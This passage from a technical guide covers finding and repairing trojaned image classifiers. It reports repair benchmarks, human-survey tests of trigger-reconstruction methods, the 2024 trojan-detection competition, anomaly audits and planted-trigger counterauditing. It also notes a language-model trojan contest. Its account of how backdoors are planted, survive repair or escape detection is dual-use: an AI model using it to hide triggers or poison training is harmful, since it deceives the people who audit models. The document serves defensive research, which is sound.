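where x is a clean image, x′ is the same image with the trigger, y is the correct label and ℓ is the cross-entropy.

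Jindal and colleagues used the faint patterns that CLIP-Inspector had reconstructed, along with a small set of labelled images, to repair models. On average, the attackers' real triggers worked 84.37% of the time before the repair and 6.10% after it. Accuracy on clean images went from 80.61% to 80.82%. The reconstructed patterns were therefore close enough to the real triggers to use for repair.

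In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) leave the original weights unchanged and train a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the network. For a layer with 512 × 512 weights, a rank-8 adapter has two matrices of 8 × 512 numbers each, or 8,192 numbers instead of 262,144. If the reconstructed trigger is compact, they train the adapter on images stamped with it. If the trigger spreads over the whole picture, which suggests that the reconstruction failed, they briefly retrain on clean images instead.

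They compared this method with four older ones on networks whose target class they had identified correctly:

| Method | Trigger still works, average | Trigger still works, median | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arazzi and Nocera's method | 19.9% | 9.7% | 78.2% |
| I-BAU | 8.3% | 5.6% | 54.6% |
| NAD | 12.7% | 9.8% | 64.5% |
| ANP | 32.2% | 9.3% | 76.9% |
| Fine-Pruning | 32.6% | 12.8% | 72.6% |

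I-BAU and NAD removed more of the trojan on average than Arazzi and Nocera's method, but they badly damaged the network. The average for Arazzi and Nocera's method is misleading because most repairs worked almost completely and a few barely worked. The success rate of blended triggers on traffic signs fell from 99% to 3.2%, while patches on CIFAR-100 still worked 46.1% of the time.

Repairing the wrong class is harmful too. In one network with a particularly well-hidden trojan, Arazzi and Nocera had four suspected target classes and tried a repair for each. Repairing the true target lowered the trigger's success rate by 54 percentage points, and the other three repairs had no effect. An engineer could use trial repairs to choose between suspects, but would need a working trigger, real or reconstructed, to measure the drop in its success rate. Repairing all ten classes at once lowered the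 same network's accuracy by about 22 points. When Arazzi and Nocera ran their whole procedure on 48 clean networks, it wrongly reported a trojan in 12, and the unnecessary repairs lowered those networks' accuracy by 2.7 points on average.

### Collecting the missing combinations

For a natural failure, the engineer can add the kind of photographs that the training data lacked. Suppose cats appear in 30% of the photographs of cartons but in only 10 of the 1,000 photographs of envelopes. Adding 414 photographs of envelopes with cats would raise the share of envelope photographs that contain cats to 424 / 1,414, or 30%, and the presence of a cat would no longer help to tell the two classes apart.

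Sarkar's shape network improved from 49.9% to 79.0% accuracy after further training on 3,000 pictures that targeted the diagnosed faults. Training it instead on 3,000 pictures drawn at random from the full balanced collection raised accuracy to 82.4%. Broad new data, when available, can therefore work better than a targeted repair. Targeting makes more sense for rare features like forks, which a random sample would seldom include.

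Generated pictures are a risky substitute for real photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) compares ResNet-50 networks trained on pictures from 13 generators. These networks scored between 52% and 99% on new pictures from the same generator but only 10% to 46% on real photographs, while a network trained on real photographs scored 73%. The oldest generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, gave the best result on real photographs. These networks learned only from generated pictures, so adding a few hundred to a real training set should do less harm. The engineer should still test the repaired model on real photographs.

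### What a repair leaves behind

TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (S − S′) / S × A′ / A

S and S′ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and A and A′ are the model's accuracies on clean images. Jindal and colleagues' averages would give a score of (84.37 − 6.10) / 84.37 × 80.82 / 80.61, or about 0.93. A repair that removed the trigger completely but halved the accuracy would score 0.5.

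In TrojAI's image tests, pruning weights scored 0.52. For the best method that Reese and colleagues list, their table gives a score of 0.97 and their text gives 0.94. This method corrects the network's activations for each incoming picture, but it first had to be trained on 288 other networks, half of them trojaned. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

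Abad and colleagues trained networks on correctly labelled images containing the known trigger. This reduced the success rate of most triggers to about chance and largely preserved accuracy on clean images. They then searched for other patterns that shift the latent activations in the same direction as the original trigger, and these often still worked. After two other kinds of repair on CIFAR-10, the original triggers worked at most 21% of the time, but new patterns worked 63% to 87%of the time.

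The search computes a separate pattern for each image, so the new patterns are not triggers in the usual sense. It can also change every colour value by up to 32 of 255 levels, which is often enough to force an ordinary network into a chosen class. Running the same search on networks that never had a trojan would show how much of its success depends on what remained of the trojan after the repair.

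### Searching the repaired model

The engineer should first test the old trigger on new photographs, along with versions of it in other sizes, colours and positions, because the repair may have trained the network to ignore only one particular picture of a fork. The engineer should then repeat the original search for the same target class from several random starting points, then with a different prior, and finally for the other classes. Running the same searches on a reference model helps to show whether a new pattern is unusually effective.

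An attack that accepts any wrong answer is a poor substitute for this search. When Abad and colleagues ran one on a CIFAR-10 network that still had its trojan, only 1.03% of the images ended up in the attacker's target class, compared with 100% for a search aimed at that class.

Repairs can also create new weaknesses, so the engineer should repeat the designed experiment. In Sarkar's outlining task, one repair reduced F for background complexity from 89.8 to 9.8 but raised it for camera angle from 2.2 to 134.5. The rise overstates the new weakness, because the repaired network made almost no errors and F can be high when a difference is tiny but very consistent. The engineer needs the error rates to judge whether the new weakness matters.

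Finally, the engineer should run these tests on the exact copy of the network that will be deployed. Arazzi and Nocera saw the success rate of one trigger designed to resist detection swing between 0% and 100% from one round of repair training to the next.

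## How often the methods find the trigger, and what an empty search means

When a search turns up no trigger, the network may not have one, or the search may have missed it. To learn how often a search misses, researchers have to test it on a network whose triggers they already know. Casper and colleagues did this in 2023 with the ResNet-50 that contains the fork trigger. They used nine methods to make pictures of its triggers and tested whether people could recognise the triggers from the pictures.

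### Twelve known triggers and ten surveys

The test covered 12 triggers: four patches, four styles and four natural features. Casper and colleagues picked the target classes at random and chose triggers that most people would recognize. To plant a style, they redrew 1 in 3,000 training images in the texture of a reference picture and changed the label. Two of the patches and two of the styles work on only one source class.

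*Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the paper, reported that accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points and that three of the four natural features worked on at least half of the images. In the final version, accuracy fell by 2.9 points and each of the four features worked on less than half of the images.

Casper and colleagues gave each method the target class and, where relevant, the source class, and used it to produce ten pictures for each trigger. They ran ten surveys, one for each method and one that showed all 90 pictures for each trigger. They sent each survey to 100 paid participants, let nobody take more than one, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Participants chose which of eight options the pictures resembled. The options were images for patch and style triggers, and words for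 natural-feature triggers. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The table gives the average share of participants who chose correctly. RFLA-Perturb is the 2021 search inside an image generator, and RFLA-Gen is the variant that retrains the generator.

| Pictures shown | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 |
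|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier visualisation of inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier visualisation of the target class | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN visualisation of inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN visualisation of the target class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
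| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The best single method scored 47% and the combination 49%, a difference small enough to be chance. Lucky guesses raise both figures. If a share k of the participants recognise the trigger and the rest guess evenly among the eight options, the share who answer correctly is

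s = k + (1 − k) / 8

With s at 49%, k is about 42%.

### Which triggers people recognised

The results for individual triggers vary much more than the averages.

| Trigger | Effect | Trigger's success rate | Best single method | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley patch | Any image → bullfrog | 96% | CPPN, target class: 97% | 70% |
| Clownfish patch | Any image → albatross | 93% | RFLA-Perturb: 93% | 73% |
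| Green star patch | Wallet → orangutan | 98% | CPPN, target class: 73% | 55% |
| Strawberry patch | Red wolf → goose | 92% | RFLA-Gen: 69% | 35% |
| Jaguar fur style | Any image → vizsla | 98% | Fourier, target class: 35% | 12% |
| Elephant skin style | Any image → ice cream | 100% | RFLA-Gen: 43% | 4% |
| Jellybean style | Piggy bank → ruler | 96% | TABOR: 45% | 7% |
| Wood grain style | Ladle → capuchin | 82% | RFLA-Perturb: 26% | 7% |
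| Fork | Any image → cicada | 31% | RFLA-Perturb: 98% | 88% |
| Apple | Any image → bucket | 39% | SNAFUE: 97% | 94% |
| Sandwich | Any image → mobile phone | 37% | RFLA-Gen: 100% | 96% |
| Doughnut | Any image → spoonbill | 43% | RFLA-Gen: 86% | 45% |

How often a trigger fooled the network was a poor predictor of how easily people recognised it. Elephant skin fooled the network every time, but only 4% of the people who saw all 90 pictures picked it out, while the fork fooled the network less than a third of the time and 88% picked it out. Whether the trigger was an object or a texture mattered more. An image generator trained on photographs of objects can draw something close to a fork, and SNAFUE can find a photograph that resembles one, but neither can paste a texture over a whole scene. The answer options may also have made the fork easier to pick out, since the word "fork" is easier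 to judge than a picture of a texture.

No method made the styles recognisable. TABOR scored 27%, but its pictures were essentially random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than like the others. A score above 12.5% is therefore weak evidence that the pictures show the trigger.

For 25 of the 108 pairings of a method with a trigger, at most 4% of participants chose correctly, far below the 12.5% expected from guessing. If 100 people guessed at random, a score that low would occur in about one survey in 280, so the pictures must have led people to a wrong option. With RFLA-Gen's pictures for the fork, for example, only 1% chose correctly. In a real search, such pictures would give the engineer a plausible but wrong idea, which is a good reason to test every idea on photographs.

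Patches that worked on any image were easier to recognise than those tied to one source class, with average scores of 43% and 24% across the nine methods. There were only two patches of each kind, so the difference could also come from their shapes and colours.

Pictures of inner neurons did worse than pictures of the target class when both used the CPPN version. A network probably recognises a fork through many neurons acting together, so a picture of any one of them shows only part of the feature.

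For each of the 12 triggers, at least one method did better alone than all nine did together. When someone makes a single guess from all 90 pictures, the misleading pictures can outweigh the useful ones. Using the best method for each trigger would have scored 72%. The engineer can't know in advance which method that is, but can look at each method's pictures separately, write down one guess per method, and test all the guesses.

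Casper and colleagues also had CLIP answer the questions, because surveys are expensive and slow. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the method. For the fork it never exceeded 5%, although 98% of people recognised the fork in RFLA-Perturb's pictures. For most methods, CLIP scored each picture separately and the program averaged the results, while people could look for what all ten pictures had in common. CLIP dates from 2021, and a current vision-language model that sees all ten pictures at once might do much better. Comparing such a model's answers with people's on known triggers would help show whether it could replace them.

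### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues opened the network to other researchers from September 2023 to March 2024. Entrants supplied ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 triggers, along with their code, and the organisers surveyed another 100 people for each entry. Entrants had to beat a score of 49%. According to the competition's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, RFLA-Gen2 came first and set a new record, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. No entry beat another on every trigger.

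Casper and colleagues conclude that, across the benchmark and the competition, several methods have helped people find all the patch and natural-feature triggers. Style triggers remain unsolved. Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER, the 2025 search that adjusts the words of a prompt, on other datasets, so those results don't show how it ranks against the 2024 entries.

The network also had four secret triggers, all natural features. Entrants could use any method and make one guess for each trigger. Hieu Minh Nguyen, who did not submit any of the four entries above, used SNAFUE.

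| Secret trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
| Trigger's success rate | 24.2% | 32.2% | 17.6% | 40.0% |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket (wrong) | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree (wrong) |
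| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel (wrong) | White dog (wrong) | Boxing gloves (wrong) |

These guesses are better evidence than the surveys because the entrants weren't given a list of answers. Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. Four of the five entrants named the chair, which fooled the network only 17.6% of the time, so even quite unreliable triggers can be found.

RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, the two entries that identified all four triggers, both compared the trojaned network with an ordinary one. The other three did not use a reference model, and several of their mistakes look like ordinary features of the target class. For example, boxing gloves go with punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum. Five entries are too few to be sure, but we would expect this pattern if ordinary features hide the trigger.

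The result for SNAFUE suggests how much the answer options can help. In the survey, participants who saw SNAFUE's pictures chose correctly for natural features 77% of the time. If open guesses were as accurate, an entrant would get at most one of four right only about 4% of the time. This is only a hint, because the triggers were different and only one person made the guesses.

FEUD's captioning was also tested without a list of possible answers. The captions Moore and Shriver published describe six of the eight patches and natural features well enough to identify them, including a clownfish, a hamburger and three doughnuts. The caption for the strawberry describes a piece of fruit with a bite taken out of it, and the one for the apple describes "a blue and green object". The captions for all four styles were wrong, including those for jellybeans (a dog in a basket with a cake) and wood grain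 (birds on a branch).

### What these tests leave out

The methods and the entrants were given the target class, while an engineer with an unfamiliar network may have 1,000 classes to check. If a scan picks out the right class 90% of the time and a person then recognises the trigger half the time, the whole search succeeds 45% of the time. The entrants also knew that a trigger existed and was an everyday object, so they had a reason to keep looking when the first pictures showed nothing.

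The surveys included no classes without a trigger, so they did not measure false alarms. Suppose a person sees something suspicious in the pictures for 5% of classes without a trigger. In a model with 1,000 classes and one real trigger, that would produce about 50 false leads. Testing each lead on photographs removes most of them, but the testing takes time.

Planting a trigger usually creates a strong link between the feature and the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues therefore warn that finding trojans may be much easier than finding real faults. Their natural-feature triggers were weaker than their patches, but still much stronger than some natural failures. For example, the flower that Wiles and colleagues found raised the rate at which a network mistook flies for bees to only 0.72%. The surveys don't show whether people could have found a failure that rare.

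Twelve triggers are also a small sample. The average for each kind of trigger comes from four cases, so replacing a very hard trigger with a very easy one could change it by up to 25 points. Surveying more people wouldn't reduce that effect. All 12 triggers are in the same convolutional network, so the scores may not carry over to a vision transformer or a network trained differently.

### Comparing pictures from normal and abnormal networks

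Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, asked whether a picture of a network's workings looks different when something is wrong with the network. They compared 12 reference ResNet-50 networks, all trained the same way from different random starting points, with 24 abnormal ones, including six with trojans.

Four of the five methods tested were attribution methods: guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, and guided Grad-CAM, which combines the first and third. The fifth, called a caricature, constructs a new picture whose activations in one layer point in the same direction as those of a photograph. The new picture exaggerates what that layer picks up from the photograph.

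For each photograph, they computed an anomaly score:

A = average distance from the references' pictures / average distance between the references' pictures

The distances come from LPIPS, a measure designed to match how similar two pictures look to people. If a suspect network's pictures are on average 0.30 from the reference networks' pictures, which are on average 0.20 from one another, the score is 1.5. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 ordinary photographs and counted a network as detected if it scored higher than all 12 references. As written, the formula also compares each reference with itself, at a distance of zero, which lowers the references' scores by about a twelfth and makes detection slightly easier.

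The table gives the number of networks each method detected. Guided Grad-CAM had the same results as Grad-CAM.

| What was abnormal | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on very noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Training on images with altered styles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
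| Trojan | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on some training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Training on blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods detected nearly all the networks in the first three rows, but most of those had noticeably lower accuracy, so a test set would have revealed the problem anyway. The other 14 mostly behaved abnormally on a small set of images, as a network with a hidden trigger does, and no method detected more than seven of them. One network was trained without any images of backpacks and got every backpack wrong, yet none of the five methods distinguished it from the reference networks.

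Caricatures detected all six trojaned networks using photographs without the trigger. This is encouraging because it means a trojan can leave traces in how a network represents ordinary images. But half of the trojans came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data, compared with about 1 in 1,500 images for the fork. The reference networks were also unusually alike. A supplier's network may differ from an engineer's references in design, data and training settings, and any of these differences could make it look abnormal.

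Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the score was higher on the images that a network handled abnormally. They used the score to tell 40 such images from 40 normal ones and computed the AUC, which is 50% for guessing. Across all methods, layers and networks, only 31% of the AUCs were above 70%, and 54% were between 40% and 60%.

Attribution methods scored 94% or higher on the trojans, but only because the researchers had supplied images containing the trigger. Caricatures had detected every trojaned network, but here they scored between 37% and 93%, depending on the layer. An engineer could therefore learn from caricatures that a network is unusual without learning what triggers its failures.

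Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their tests easy, so a method that fails them is probably not sensitive enough to rely on. Even a method that passes may still fail on a real network. An engineer who notices nothing odd in a network's attribution maps for ordinary photographs therefore has hardly any evidence that the network is sound.

### What an empty search rules out

An empty search is evidence against the triggers it would probably have found, but provides almost no evidence about the others. Suppose that of 1,000 hypothetical networks, 910 have no trigger, 30 have a patch as a trigger, 30 have a style and 30 have an object. The search finds half of the patches, a tenth of the styles and four fifths of the objects, which is close to RFLA-Perturb's scores in the survey. The engineer tests every lead, so no clean network is falsely reported to have a trigger.

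| Network has | Before the search | Search finds | Search comes back empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 910 | – | 910 |
| Patch trigger | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Style trigger | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Object trigger | 30 | 24 | 6 |

Of the 1,000 networks, 90 have a trigger, or 9%. Among the 958 where the search finds nothing, 48 have one, or 5%. An empty search therefore nearly halves the risk, but more than half of the remaining triggers are styles. The engineer can reasonably say that an object trigger is now unlikely, but knows little more about styles than before.

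Repeating the same search would mainly reduce the 15 and the 6. More runs help only when the search could have produced the trigger but happened not to. A search for small patches, for example, has a prior that excludes a texture covering the whole image, however many times it is run. In the tests by Wang, Mei and colleagues, K-Arm classified every network with a colour-filter trigger as clean, and running it again would have given the same wrong result. A search with a different prior would be a better use of the time.

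The priors also include easily overlooked choices about what to search. SNAFUE can return only pictures in its collection, and TextCAVs can return only words on its list. A patch search that samples pictures of geese will miss a star that triggers failures only in pictures of wallets. Even a large set of different searches could miss a trigger, because in theory somebody can plant one that no search of this kind could find in a practical amount of time.

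### Measuring the search on planted triggers

The rates in that example come from someone else's network and from people choosing among eight options. An engineer can measure the rates for the actual search by planting known triggers in copies of the network under test. Denain and Steinhardt call this "counterauditing" and argue that regular audits need it. One way to do it is as follows:

1. A colleague chooses the triggers and target classes and keeps them secret from the searcher.
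2. The colleague plants them by briefly retraining copies of the network on poisoned data.
3. The colleague also retrains some copies for the same time on the same images without poisoning them.
4. The searcher examines all the copies with the methods, time and stopping rule planned for the real network.
5. The colleague counts the triggers found and the false reports on the unpoisoned copies.

The triggers should include weak ones. The colleague can vary their strength by changing how many images to poison, then check it on new photographs. The results might be:

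| Planted object trigger works on | Copies | Searcher named the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% of images | 20 | 18 |
| About 30% of images | 20 | 16 |
| About 5% of images | 20 | 2 |

If the searcher then finds nothing in the real network, the network probably has no object trigger as strong as the fork, but it could easily have a weaker one that works on 5% of images. The colleague would need another set of copies for styles and another for patches, because finding object triggers doesn't show that the searcher can find those.

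Even 20 copies give only a rough estimate. If the searcher finds the trigger in 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to 94%. Finding it in all of ten copies is consistent with a true rate as low as 74%, and finding it in none of ten with a rate as high as 26%. A search would have to find 59 out of 59 triggers for us to be 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of such triggers.

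Planting many triggers in one copy, as Casper and colleagues did, saves time and works for methods that examine one class at a time. But it would distort a test of Neural Cleanse, which can fail when many classes have triggers. For that kind of scan, each copy should contain only one trigger.

When testing a method that uses a reference model, such as TextCAVs or RFLA-Gen2, the searcher should also choose a reference that will be available for the real network, such as an ordinary ImageNet model. The original network differs from its copy only in the short retraining and the planted trigger. Using it as the reference would probably make the method perform better in the test than in the real search, where no untouched version of the network exists.

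Before starting, the colleague also has to decide what counts as finding a trigger, because a pattern that causes the failure may not be the one somebody planted. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) describes an extreme case from a 2023 competition on language models. Entrants knew which outputs the trojans produced and had to reconstruct the phrases that triggered them. In the best run, the reconstructed phrases forced the right output 98.7% of the time, but their similarity to the planted phrases was only 0.167, compared with 0.14 for random sentences. Similarly, an image search could return noise that produces "cicada" every time but shows no hint of a fork. The colleague should count that as detecting a weakness in the class but not as identifying the trigger.

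Planted triggers differ from natural failures, which a network learns over its whole training instead of in a few extra passes. The colleague can imitate natural failures more closely by retraining a copy on correctly labelled images in which a harmless feature appears with one class more often than it should. Denain and Steinhardt did something similar when they printed the class number on 10% to 100% of their training images. If a search finds planted forks but misses these features, it is suitable for catching sabotage, but the colleague also needs other methods to look for faults that nobody planted.
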